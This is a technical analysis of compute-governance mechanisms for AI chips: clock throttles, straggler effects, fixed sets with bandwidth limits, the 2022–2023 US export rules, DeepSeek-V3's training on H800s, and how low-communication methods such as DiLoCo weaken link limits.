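At six operations per parameter per token, a run of 10^26 operations on a model with a trillion parameters would use about 17 trillion tokens. The formula gives a critical batch of about 38 million tokens for such a run, but this is only a rough guide because it extrapolates a long way from small models. The batch comes to about 1,900 tokens per chip across 20,000 chips, and about 470 across 80,000. Each copy of a model this size would be spread over many chips, which would pool their shares, so it would still have plenty of text to work on. Batch size would therefore probably not stop an owner from making up for a fourfold slowdown by using four times as many chips. It would be a serious obstacle to making up for a cut to 1%, which would take two million chips with about 19 tokens each.

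Larger runs do not relax this limit much. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) predicts, from a conjecture about how models learn, that the critical batch size grows with roughly the sixth root of the computing used. With ten times the computing, a run could then use a batch only about 1.5 times larger.

Communication gets harder as a cluster grows, because more chips have to exchange results before each update. A clock throttle partly cancels this effect. Each chip computes at a quarter of its normal speed but its network links still run at full speed, so it has four times as long to exchange the results of each step. Adding throttled chips may therefore be easier than adding the same number of full-speed ones, unless the throttle also slows the links.

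Money, electricity and supply look like stronger limits. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the price of an H100 at $25,000 to $30,000, so another 60,000 would cost $1.5 billion to $1.8 billion. The original 20,000 draw up to 14 megawatts at their rated 700 watts each. Even if throttling halved each chip's consumption, 80,000 would need 28 megawatts, and the owner would also have to house and cool them.

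How much these limits matter depends on the owner. A smuggler with 2,400 chips, like the one CNAS described, cannot easily find another 7,200. A large AI company might already have the chips and could move them over from inference. It could also buy more, although new chips from the same manufacturers would presumably carry the same throttle. A government might be willing to wait 19 months. An authority would therefore have to set the throttle based on the chips the owner has or could get, and for the largest owners, cutting clocks to a quarter of their normal speed would not be enough.

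### Why one slow chip can delay thousands

Slowing only a few chips can hold back training far out of proportion to their number. The chips in a training run must exchange results at every step, so all of them wait for the slowest one, which engineers call a straggler.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) ran the clearest experiment, reported in *Malleus*. They trained a 110-billion-parameter model on 64 A800s, a version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China, and slowed a single GPU by a factor of roughly 2.6 by running another program on it. With Nvidia's Megatron-LM training software, the time per step more than doubled, from 19.2 seconds to 41.4, although the cluster had lost only about 1% of its computing capacity. When they slowed one GPU by a factor of about 5.4, a step took 85.1 seconds.

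Clocks also slow by accident in commercial data centres, often because of heat. *Guard* (Liu, Patni and colleagues, 2026) describes a GPU in Amazon's training clusters whose clock fell from 1.93 to 1.38 GHz as its temperature rose from 50°C to 77°C. In an Alibaba case from *SysOM-AI* (2026), one GPU overheated and dropped from 1.41 to 1.20 GHz. Fixing it raised the throughput of the whole training job by 30%. The clock alone can't explain that gain, because restoring it would speed up even fully compute-bound work by only 17.5%.

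Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, estimated how much stragglers slow training at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Using records of 3,079 training jobs from early 2024, each on at least 128 GPUs, they simulated how long every job would have taken without stragglers. Stragglers made 42.5% of the jobs at least 10% slower and wasted 10.4% of all the GPU time. Most of this delay had causes other than slow chips, commonly an uneven division of the model between chips and differences in the length of the training texts. Faulty machines explained most of the delay in only 1.7% of the affected jobs, but those jobs took 3.04 times as long as they would have without stragglers, compared with 1.28 times for affected jobs in general.

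Other clusters have had more trouble with hardware. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) cites a study of clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs, in which slow components affected 59% of jobs that used 512 to 1,024 GPUs and delayed them by about 35% on average.

### Throttling only some of the chips

These results suggest that slowing a small share of chips could greatly slow a training run while barely affecting work that chips do independently. Suppose an authority slows 200 of the 20,000 chips to a quarter of their speed. A compute-bound run that divides its work evenly among the chips would take about four times as long. Inference servers that work independently would together lose less than 1% of their capacity, even if their work were compute-bound. The authority would not need to reach every chip, which would help if some owners had disabled the mechanism on part of their stock.

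Owners could counter the throttling of a few chips, because operators already look for slow chips and remove them. *ARGUS* (2026) describes a job on about 4,000 GPUs in which a few chips had become more than 150 times slower at some operations. Training returned to normal speed once staff had excluded the affected machines. At Alibaba, *SysOM-AI* cut the median time for diagnosing a problem from days to about ten minutes. An owner who removed the 200 throttled chips would lose 1% of the cluster.

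The owner could even keep using them. Li and colleagues wrote software that measures each GPU's speed and gives the slow ones less work. With it, the step that had taken 41.4 seconds took 20.1. They also worked out the best possible result. If n of N chips are slow, and chip i takes x_i times as long as normal, then:

best possible time ÷ normal time = N ÷ ((N − n) + 1/x_1 + … + 1/x_n)

Against a prepared owner, a partial throttle removes no more than the computing power of the chips it slows. If the authority throttled 200 of 20,000 chips so that each took four times as long, the 146-day run would take 1.008 times as long, a delay of about a day. If it throttled half the chips, the run would take 1.6 times as long. A serious delay would therefore require throttling most of the cluster.

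An authority might do better by throttling different chips from one moment to the next. *EROICA* (2025) investigated a job on 2,560 H800s, the Chinese-market version of the H100, that took 9 seconds per step instead of 5. One of several causes was throttling on more than 300 GPUs. It came in bursts of 0.1 to 10 milliseconds, too short to set off Nvidia's alerts, and the slow chips changed from one check to the next. The software from Li and colleagues could not have kept up with such changes, because it needed 10 to 30 seconds to plan a new division of work and up to 5 more to carry it out. Engineers eventually traced the problem to particular racks, and a determined owner might do the same with a deliberate throttle, though none of these studies tested one.

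Stragglers are also a risk for lawful users. If licences lapsed on a few chips in the middle of an authorised run, thousands of others would slow down with them until staff renewed the licences or removed those chips from the run.

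## Limiting the links between chips

An owner with enough chips can make up for slow clocks by using more chips. This is less effective against a limit on the links between chips, because every chip that joins a training run has to exchange results with others. Link limits may also be more selective than clock limits, restricting large training runs while interfering less with serving models. A small group of chips can serve a model while sending little more than questions and answers over the outside network, but a large training run has to move a full set of updates at every step.

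*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the bandwidth needed to train and to serve DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters. In training, each copy of the model would have to send about 1.3 terabytes of updates per step and receive as much, or roughly 130 gigabytes a second each way if a step takes ten seconds. A rack of 72 GPUs serving the same model to users would need about 1.4 megabytes a second, nearly 100,000 times less. A limit between those two figures could slow training severely without the rack's users noticing.

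### The fixed set

The main proposal is the fixed set, a group of chips with fast links to one another and only slow links to anything else. The idea appeared in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for hardware that could limit large-scale training. BIS gave the example of a set of up to 256 accelerators, together with their ordinary processors and network cards. Traffic between the set and anything outside it would be limited to 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction. The network cards of 256 H100s can normally send a combined total of about 12,800 gigabytes a second. BIS intended the limit to leave small and medium-scale training possible.

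A 2024 RAND working paper by Kulp and colleagues named the design. According to Ansari, the design would allow fast communication only within a set, or "pod", of preauthorised chips. Ansari adds that CNAS discussed the limit of 1 gigabyte a second in its 2024 report on governable chips. The H100 already has the fast links, called NVLink, but nothing yet enforces the limit on links to chips outside the pod.

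The chips also need a way to recognise one another. BIS suggested that each device could give the others a cryptographic signature and keep its private signing key in a tamperproof part of its silicon. A chip would presumably check these signatures when it started, open its fast links to members of its set and limit all other traffic to the low rate. Processors and network cards would need the same controls, because an accelerator's data leaves through them and an ordinary network card would forward it anywhere at full speed.

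The limit could be applied at several points along that route. In Nvidia's GB300 racks, each GPU reaches the rest of the cluster through its own network card and then two layers of switches, according to the company's *Networking Physical Topologies*. Firmware or dedicated circuits in the chip could block fast connections to unfamiliar chips. The network card could cap its own rate, or a device at the edge of the rack could slow all traffic passing through it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite a 2026 prototype by Amodo that uses DPUs, network cards with their own processors, to limit each tray of chips.

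Limits outside the chip would be quicker to introduce. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, proposed network equipment with a physical switch between very slow and normal communication, so that inspectors and cameras could see the setting. They estimated that this would take less than two years. Inspectors would have to look for hidden connections, and each pod might need a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The switch would also make it easy for a government that abandoned an agreement to restore full speed.

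A smuggler, though, would leave the network equipment behind, so only a limit built into the chip would still apply to stolen hardware. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Ramiah and colleagues (2025) expect such a limit to need several years of development and the manufacturers' cooperation. Ansari calls chip-level restrictions speculative and external ones near-term. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* nevertheless lists fixed sets and bandwidth limits among the ways to make exported chips less useful in restricted regions or for prohibited work.

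A fixed set would count as a remote throttle only if an authority could change its membership or its limit from a distance. Scher and Thiergart's physical switch is reversible, but someone has to be in the building to move it.

### One training step over slower links

Suppose a developer trains a model of 70 billion parameters on 1,024 chips. The developer keeps 16 copies of the model, spreads each copy over 64 chips and processes 4 million tokens per step. Each chip sustains 400 trillion operations a second. At six operations per parameter per token, the arithmetic takes:

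6 × 70 billion × 4 million ÷ (1,024 × 400 trillion) = 4.1 seconds

The 16 copies then combine their updates in an all-reduce. With two bytes for each parameter, a full set of updates is 140 gigabytes, and each chip holds one sixty-fourth of it, about 2.2 gigabytes. Fifteen chips in the other copies hold updates for the same part of the model. In a common method, the ring all-reduce, these 16 chips pass portions around a ring until each has the finished sum of one portion. They then pass the sums around until every chip has them all. Each chip sends 15/16 of its piece in both rounds:

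2 × (15/16) × 140 gigabytes ÷ 64 = 4.1 gigabytes

At 50 gigabytes a second, the speed of an H100's network card, the chips take about 0.08 seconds to exchange updates. At 0.5 gigabytes a second, they take 8.2 seconds. If the chips can exchange updates while they compute, the whole step takes 8.2 seconds, twice as long as the arithmetic alone. If they have to finish computing first, the step takes 12.3 seconds, three times as long as the arithmetic.

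A cut in link speed might not slow training unless it is very deep. If chips can exchange data entirely while they compute, the exchange takes longer than the computation only when the speed per chip falls below 1 gigabyte a second, so the first 98% of the reduction would not delay the developer.

BIS's limit of 1 gigabyte a second applies to a whole set of 256 chips, which leaves each chip about 4 megabytes a second. This is much stricter than a limit of 0.5 gigabytes a second per chip. The 1,024 chips in the example would form four sets, each holding four copies of the model. The copies within a set could combine their updates at full speed. Each set would then have to send 2 × (3/4) × 140 = 210 gigabytes to the others, which would take 210 seconds. The step would take more than 50 times as long as before.

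A developer would do better to train on one set of 256 chips, leave the other three sets out of the run and accept a fourfold slowdown. One set working alone would finish the same step in 16.4 seconds, because it would not need to exchange data with chips outside the set.

A fixed set therefore works mainly by making additional sets useless to a single training run, so the slowdown depends on how many chips the developer wanted to use. A run planned for 1,024 chips slows by a factor of four, and one planned for 100,000 by a factor of about 390. A clock throttle slows small and large runs equally.

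Joining sets would also slow training at frontier scale. For the trillion-parameter model described earlier, with its batch of 38 million tokens, one set would take about 2,200 seconds per step. If many sets were joined, each would have to send nearly 4,000 gigabytes per step, which would take almost 4,000 seconds. A single set would need about 31 years to complete 10^26 operations. These results assume that the chips exchange full updates at every step, and training methods that exchange them rarely would weaken the limit considerably.

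### Set size and memory

Training also needs much more memory than inference. Besides each parameter, the chips store its update and the running averages that the training algorithm uses to adjust it. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from a company that develops checks on how people use AI chips, gives the conventional total as about 16 bytes per parameter. Training a model with 70 billion parameters therefore takes 1.1 terabytes, or at least 14 chips with 80 gigabytes each, before counting intermediate results. Serving the same model at two bytes per parameter takes 140 gigabytes, which fits easily on eight such chips.

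A set of eight chips would therefore serve the model well but could not train it in the ordinary way. The developer would have to divide each copy of the model among several sets, which would have to pass along bulky intermediate results for every token. Scher and Thiergart calculated that identifying a token from the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B takes at most 17 bits. Between that model's layers, the same token becomes 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, about 15,000 times as much data.

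In one worked example, an owner claims to be serving users from 128 pods but has secretly divided one enormous model among them. Even if the model passed only 5,000 numbers per token, a link of 125 kilobytes a second would carry 12.5 tokens a second. Compressing the data a hundredfold would raise that to 1,250, still far below the 2.6 million or so tokens a second that Meta's training run processed.

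Lucid Computing's design uses this memory gap. Each pod is one Nvidia GB200 rack, with 72 GPUs and 13.5 terabytes of HBM, and its traffic with the outside is capped at 1 gigabit (125 megabytes) a second in each direction. Lucid considers a case where the largest permitted model has 6 trillion parameters and someone tries to train one with 60 trillion. Storing one copy of the larger model during training would take the HBM of 36 to 71 racks, so much of the traffic that normally stays on fast links would have to cross the slow links between racks. The cap alone would make ordinary pipeline training about 220 times slower.

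The design also has a router that sends each request to a randomly chosen rack, which makes it hard for one rack to pass its results to the next. Lucid estimates that this produces a slowdown of at least 350 times, even if the owner compresses the traffic. The estimate comes from an analysis generated by Anthropic's Claude, and nobody had built or attacked the design when Lucid published it. The estimate also assumes that the auditors control which racks share a router. If the owner could choose, it could fill one router's group with racks that hold the same part of the model, and the slowdown might fall to about 25 times.

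An authority could not stop all serious training just by sizing the sets to fit the permitted models. At 16 bytes per parameter, the HBM in one GB200 rack could hold a model of about 840 billion parameters during training, and 256 older 80-gigabyte chips could hold one of 1.3 trillion. The main obstacle inside a set is time, and better chips reduce it, so a rule that counts only chips would become weaker with each generation. Lucid assumes that a rack sustains about 2.9 × 10^17 operations a second in training with 8-bit numbers. That is nearly three times the rate of the 256 chips in the earlier example, so a rack could complete 10^26 operations in about 11 years instead of 31.

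### Inference within a set

The best measurements of inference come from Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who rented two servers with two A100s in each. Training models across both servers produced 2 to 3 gigabytes a second of traffic between them. Generating text with a 70-billion-parameter model on one server produced about 10 kilobytes a second. Image generation peaked at 700 kilobytes a second, and short videos needed less because the chips spent longer computing each one. A hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would have allowed text, image and video generation to continue but kept the training runs from finishing in a reasonable time.

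The text model fitted inside one server, but the largest models do not. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, more than eight 80-gigabyte H100s can hold. Limiting sets to eight H100s would therefore block normal inference on it as well as training. Scher and Thiergart suggest that around 128 chips would allow efficient inference. Lucid's 6-trillion-parameter model takes 6 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which leaves about 7 terabytes of a GB200 rack's memory for users' intermediate results. A model three times as large would not fit in the rack. An authority would then have to choose between blocking the new model and permitting larger sets, which could also train larger models.

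Loading a model at normal speed can exceed the limit. At the 125 kilobytes a second that Scher and Thiergart propose, Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days to load into the chips' memory. They suggest allowing fast communication occasionally, for example once every 48 hours, but an owner might also use that time to exchange training updates. A 6-terabyte model would load in about 13 hours under Lucid's limit and in 100 minutes under BIS's.

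Limiting only outgoing traffic would avoid much of this problem, and BIS's wording allows it. Loading a model onto a set only requires the set to receive data, while in an all-reduce every set must also send it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest another possibility, in which a server that the inspectors trust checks each model before passing it to the chips.

Images need more bandwidth than text. If 72 A100s generated images at the same rate as the two A100s in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, their combined peaks could reach 25 megabytes a second, and newer chips would produce more. Lucid estimates 30 to 60 megabytes a second for a rack that reads many images, which is one reason its cap is relatively high. Under Scher and Thiergart's much lower limit, some pods might have to handle only text.

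In Lucid's design, racks could accept only inference requests, so AI agents would have to run web searches and code elsewhere. Each result would return as a new request, and because the router might send it to a different rack, the chips would have to process the entire conversation again. Lucid thinks developers could adapt their serving software with modest work, but expects much more disruption to fine-tuning, interactive debugging and research code.

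### Reinforcement learning and scientific computing

Link limits would probably slow reinforcement learning much less than initial training. Many sets of chips could generate answers independently while one set updated the parameters. After each update, that set would have to send out the new parameters, which for the 70-billion-parameter model would be 140 gigabytes and take 140 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If generating a batch of answers took ten minutes, the transfer would lengthen the cycle by less than a quarter. The delay would be shorter still if the other sets kept generating answers with the old parameters during the transfer.

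That would benefit a company doing permitted work, but it would also leave a route for prohibited training. Scher and Thiergart raise a similar concern about training that depends mostly on data generated by other models, since a link limit would not slow the generation of that data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning or LoRA, a method that trains only a small number of additional parameters and so requires chips to exchange much less data.

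Limiting the links could greatly slow scientific computing. A weather model typically divides the atmosphere into blocks, and at every step the chips that handle neighbouring blocks exchange the values along their shared edges. Suppose each set of chips simulates a cube with 2,000 cells along each side and stores ten eight-byte values per cell. The six faces contain 24 million cells, so the set has to send about 1.9 gigabytes per step, which takes 1.9 seconds at 1 gigabyte a second. If the set could otherwise compute a step in a tenth of a second, the simulation would run about 19 times slower.

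A simulation that fits inside one set would keep its full speed. So would separate runs, such as the slightly different forecasts that meteorologists compare to judge how certain a prediction is. But the limit would slow a large simulation that needs several sets, because it relies on fast links between them, as frontier training does. Exempting approved scientific centres might help, but the authority would then have to rely on inspections or the owner's word to know what the chips were doing.

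### The missing threshold

Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody in the literature had quantified which bandwidth limits would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate high-performance computing. Later work by Sarbakysh and Moskvin and by Lucid Computing does not fill that gap for scientific computing. Researchers have proposed several figures for inference, one of which predates Ansari's review.

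Scher and Thiergart derived theirs from Meta's training of Llama 3.1 405B, which mostly used groups of 128 H100s:

1. Each group would have to send and receive about 812 gigabytes of updates every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second each way.
2. If the same group served users, it could read about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, this takes 85 kilobytes a second, about 1.5 million times less than training.
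3. Developers might reduce training traffic 10,000-fold by compressing updates and exchanging them less often. Training would then need only 13.1 megabytes a second.
4. To slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold, the limit would have to be around 125 kilobytes a second.

Scher and Thiergart presented the result as an illustration, based mainly on one way of dividing up training. The limit of 125 kilobytes a second leaves little room for inference, since it is only about 1.5 times the 85 they calculated for text. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes a second for a modern 72-GPU rack, more than 11 times the limit. Compressing text would help, but a limit chosen for H100s could still slow lawful services on newer hardware.

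The proposed limits vary greatly, as the table shows. Where a source gives a limit for a whole group of chips, the last column shows that limit divided by the number of chips.

| Source | Group | Limit on outside traffic | Average per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Up to 256 accelerators | 1 gigabyte a second in at least one direction | 3.9 megabytes a second |
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 H100s | 125 kilobytes a second each way | 1 kilobyte a second |
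| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 A100s | 1 megabyte a second | 0.5 megabytes a second |
| Lucid Computing | 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack | 125 megabytes a second each way | 1.7 megabytes a second |

The limits differ partly because of the hardware and partly because of what each is meant to stop. Scher and Thiergart set theirs to stop training that already exchanges very little data, while Lucid relies on the model being too large for one rack and on the random router. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* cites a proposed international agreement that uses a link of more than 25 gigabits (about 3.1 gigabytes) a second as one criterion for treating separate groups of chips as a single cluster. That figure helps determine which clusters owners must register, not how slow a link must be to prevent training.

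Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment is the strongest evidence so far that a usable limit exists for inference, but it used only four GPUs. The monitoring software ran on the owner's own machines, where the owner could easily falsify the readings. Scher supervised the project, so it was not independent of the earlier proposal. The tests left out scientific work such as weather simulation, and the everyday experiments that take up much of AI companies' computing.

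## How far reduced links have held training back

Evidence about slow links also comes from systems much larger than Sarbakysh and Moskvin's four GPUs. US export rules led Nvidia to sell chips with slower links in China, and Chinese companies trained large models on them. Researchers who wanted to combine distant data centres developed training methods that need very little communication. Both cases show how developers respond to slow links, though neither was meant to test a throttle.

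### The 2022 threshold

In October 2022, BIS began requiring licences to export certain chips to China. A chip needed a licence only if its connections to other chips, excluding memory, could carry at least 600 gigabytes a second in both directions combined, and its processing performance was at least 4,800. BIS calculated processing performance by multiplying trillions of operations a second by the number of bits in each operation.

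The A100 reached both thresholds. Its NVLink connections carry 600 gigabytes a second, and its 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers give a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Since a chip had to reach both thresholds to be restricted, Nvidia could keep selling the same arithmetic speed in China if it slowed the links. It did this first with the A800, a version of the A100, and then with the H800, a version of the H100 announced in March 2023.

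| Chip | NVLink speed, both directions together | Cut from the original |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 gigabytes a second | |
| A800 | 400 gigabytes a second | 33% |
| H100 | 900 gigabytes a second | |
| H800 | 400 gigabytes a second | 56% |

Nvidia lists the A800's link speed in its datasheet for a workstation version of the chip. The cap on that speed was fixed. According to The Express Tribune, an Nvidia spokesperson said the A800 met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it".

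Chinese customers seemed to find the slower links tolerable. The Taipei Times (2023) reported industry estimates that the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks and could double some costs. Naveen Rao, head of MosaicML, a start-up that helped companies run AI on limited hardware, expected developers to get around the limit with better algorithms. The H800 was still an improvement for Chinese firms, and Tencent estimated that systems using it would cut the training time for its largest model from 11 days to four. These were mostly forecasts, because Nvidia had not yet shipped the chip in high volumes in May 2023.

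Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, said the gap between the Chinese market and others would widen quickly as training requirements doubled every six to 12 months. That was plausible, since a fixed cap would hold Chinese customers at 400 gigabytes a second while Nvidia's other chips got faster links. But the rule changed five months later, before his prediction could be tested.

### Why BIS dropped the link test

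In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed link speed from the test. In *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), BIS attributed the change to public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of the earlier rule's effect on national security. In the rule itself, BIS said it had learned that some chips outside the 2022 controls could provide "nearly comparable" capability for training AI models.

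Under the new rule, any chip with a processing score of 4,800 or more needed a licence, however slow its links were. This covered the A800, which had the same score as the A100, 4,992. BIS also added a test of performance density, roughly the processing score divided by the chip's area, to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips instead. In a filing to investors, Nvidia (2023) listed the A100, A800, H100 and H800 among the products that now needed licences.

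In the same rule, BIS still sought to limit links by asking for hardware to enforce fixed sets. These would limit each chip to about 4 megabytes a second, roughly 1/50,000 of what the H800's NVLink carries in each direction. The failure of the milder limit therefore does not settle whether this stricter one would work.

### DeepSeek-V3 on slower links

The best-documented large training run on the H800 produced DeepSeek-V3. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek trained this mixture-of-experts model on 2,048 of the chips (DeepSeek, 2024). V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Initial training on 14.8 trillion tokens took less than two months and used 2.664 million GPU-hours, and later stages brought the total to 2.788 million. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.6 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour and excluding earlier research and experiments.

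DeepSeek made several design choices that reduced its dependence on fast links:

- It avoided tensor parallelism, which relies on fast links. This required careful savings in memory, because each chip then had to hold larger pieces of the model.
- It wrote a scheduling method called DualPipe, which feeds text into the pipeline of chips from both ends. A chip can then compute on one portion of text while it exchanges data about another, so most of the communication takes no extra time.
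- It limited how far each token's data had to travel. The experts, or sub-networks, sat on different servers, and the model could choose experts from at most four servers for any one token.
- It gave each server eight network cards of 400 gigabits (50 gigabytes) a second. Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, present these as compensation for the slower NVLink.

These choices had drawbacks. DualPipe keeps two copies of the model's parameters, which takes extra memory, although *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work found the two-way schedule unnecessary. DeepSeek also reserved 20 of each chip's 132 cores (about 15%) for communication, which made them unavailable for training arithmetic.

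The chips still worked at a respectable rate. Zhao and colleagues estimate that training V3 took about 250 billion operations per token. At 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, each chip sustained:

250 billion × 1 trillion ÷ (180,000 × 3,600 seconds) = 386 trillion operations a second

The H800 has the same peak as the H100, 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so this is 39% of the peak, close to the 40% assumed earlier for an ordinary run on H100s. That figure somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because it did much of the arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, for which the peak is twice as high. DeepSeek did not publish a matching run on H100s, so the time it lost to slower links is unknown, but the loss did not prevent it from training a competitive model.

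### From half speed to a hundredth

V3 is weak evidence about the effect of a much deeper cut, partly because the export rule slowed NVLink but not the links between servers, which a fixed set would restrict most. Traffic between servers went through network cards as fast as those usually used with H100s.

A rough calculation shows how much room those cards had. In each of about 60 layers, V3 sends roughly 7,000 numbers per token to as many as four servers and gets as many back from each. Zhao and colleagues give one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. Training repeats the exchange when it works backwards through the model, which gives:

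7,000 × 3 bytes × 4 servers × 60 layers × 2 passes = about 10 megabytes per token

Each H800 averaged about 1,500 tokens a second, so its network card had to carry about 15 gigabytes a second in each direction, well below its limit of 50. At half speed the card could still have kept up if the chips exchanged data while they computed. At a hundredth of its speed, or 0.5 gigabytes a second, the exchanges would have taken about 30 times as long as the computing.

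As in the 1,024-chip example, a cut in link speed adds little training time until the chips take longer to exchange data than to compute. DeepSeek similarly said that its own method avoids delays as the model grows only if the ratio of computing to communication stays constant.

A deep cut would also slow inference if a model's experts sat on both sides of the slow link. Zhao and colleagues calculated how fast V3 could answer a user if every chip held one expert and communicated through a network card running at 50 gigabytes per second. Each of the 61 layers would take at least 242 microseconds, for a total of 14.76 milliseconds per token, which would limit output to about 67 tokens per second. With the 900-gigabyte-per-second links of Nvidia's GB200 racks, the limit would be about 1,200. By the same arithmetic, a network card at a hundredth of its normal speed would allow less than one token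 per second. A link limit can avoid slowing inference on such models only if a whole working copy of the model fits inside one set of chips.

### Training that exchanges updates rarely

DeepSeek overlapped its communication with computing. Another approach is to avoid most of the communication. Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), in 2023. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) traces DiLoCo's ideas to federated learning, in which many consumer devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central computer.

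DiLoCo divides the chips into groups with fast internal links. Training then proceeds in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same copy of the model and takes its own share of the training text.
2. Each group trains its copy for a fixed number of steps, often written H, without contacting the others. The chips inside a group still exchange updates at every step, and an ordinary training algorithm, the inner optimiser, adjusts the parameters.
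3. Each group subtracts its new parameters from those it had at the start of the round. The result records how far its copy has moved, and in which direction.
4. The groups exchange these changes over the slow links and average them.
5. A second algorithm, the outer optimiser, applies the average to the parameters from the start of the round. It usually adds some momentum, meaning that it continues partly in the direction of earlier rounds.
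6. Every group takes the resulting parameters and begins the next round. It keeps the running averages that its inner optimiser has built up.

Suppose one parameter starts a round at 1.00 and three groups move it to 1.08, 1.10 and 1.12. The average change is 0.10. An outer optimiser that applies 70% of that change moves the parameter to 1.07, or slightly further if earlier rounds pushed it in the same direction.

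The groups exchange about as much data as in one ordinary all-reduce, but only once every H steps. In the 1,024-chip example, each 4.1-second step needed an 8.2-second exchange at 0.5 gigabytes a second. Exchanging every 100 steps instead adds 8.2 ÷ 100 = 0.08 seconds to the average step. Even if the chips had to stop computing to communicate, the throttle would slow training by about 2% instead of making it take three times as long.

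Later versions of DiLoCo lose even less time to communication. In 2025, Douillard and colleagues published Streaming DiLoCo, which sends different parts of the model at different times and lets the chips keep training while the data travels. Every group must still finish an exact exchange before continuing, and *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reduces this wait by letting the groups' copies of the model differ slightly. The groups mix their older parameters in the background and stop only to mix the latest changes. In its experiments, the chips spent much more of their time computing, and the models learned about as well as with DiLoCo. But letting the copies differ more can make training less stable.

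### The largest runs so far

In the original DiLoCo experiments, eight groups of chips matched the quality of ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. The largest model had only 400 million parameters, so these experiments are now mainly of historical interest. In late 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used a version of the method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers spread over three continents. The chips spent 83% of their time computing, or 96% when all the computers were in the United States.

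A more demanding test used Decoupled DiLoCo, the version of DiLoCo described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that it trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. It needed 236 times less bandwidth than training that exchanges updates at every step, and the model did as well on standard language benchmarks as one trained in a single data centre.

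The fastest of these links carried five gigabits a second, or about 0.6 gigabytes, which is slower than the 1 gigabyte a second that BIS suggested for a fixed set. At two bytes per parameter, one full set of updates for the model would have taken 38 to 96 seconds to send, so an ordinary training run would have spent nearly all its time waiting for updates.

Decoupled DiLoCo also lets groups with different generations of chips run at their own speeds, and a failed group delays only the next outer update. This would help an owner if an authority had slowed some of the owner's chips more than others, because the slowest chips would mostly delay their own group.

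The largest model trained in this way over the internet appears to be Covenant-72B, which independent participants finished in 2026 using a related method. It has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, an eighth of what DeepSeek-V3 needed and less than 1% of a 10^26-operation run.

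### Low-communication training against a fixed set

These methods greatly weaken BIS's version of the fixed set. With 1,024 chips in four sets, an exchange takes 210 seconds at BIS's limit, so a developer who exchanged updates at every step was better off using only one set, which made training four times slower. Exchanging every 100 steps adds an average of 2.1 seconds to each 4.1-second step, so training is only about 1.5 times slower than with unrestricted links. If the chips can keep training during the exchange, it adds no delay, because 100 steps take 410 seconds, longer than the exchange itself.

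The table applies four proposed limits to the same four sets, although their designers intended them for groups of different sizes. The last column shows how many steps the developer would have to run between exchanges to keep the delay to 10%, if the chips stopped for each exchange.

| Limit on each set's outside traffic | Time for one exchange | Steps between exchanges for a 10% delay |
|---|---|---|
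| BIS: 1 gigabyte a second | 3.5 minutes | About 500 |
| Lucid Computing: 125 megabytes a second | 28 minutes | About 4,100 |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin: 1 megabyte a second | 2.4 days | About 510,000 |
| Scher and Thiergart: 125 kilobytes a second | 19 days | About 4.1 million |

The original DiLoCo experiments exchanged updates about every 500 steps, so BIS's limit is within the range that researchers have already tried. Lucid's limit would require waiting about 4,000 steps between exchanges. The developer could reduce this to about 1,000 steps by compressing the updates from 16 bits per number to four. *A Link Budget for Learning* (2026), a study of the fibre links needed to train across data centres, cites several compression methods.

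The two lowest limits would still restrict training. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, at 4 million tokens per step, needs 350,000 steps, which take about 17 days. Under Scher and Thiergart's limit, a single uncompressed exchange would take longer than the whole run. Their limit is low enough to account for a 10,000-fold reduction in training traffic, over 40 times the reduction reported for Decoupled DiLoCo, but it leaves little bandwidth for inference.

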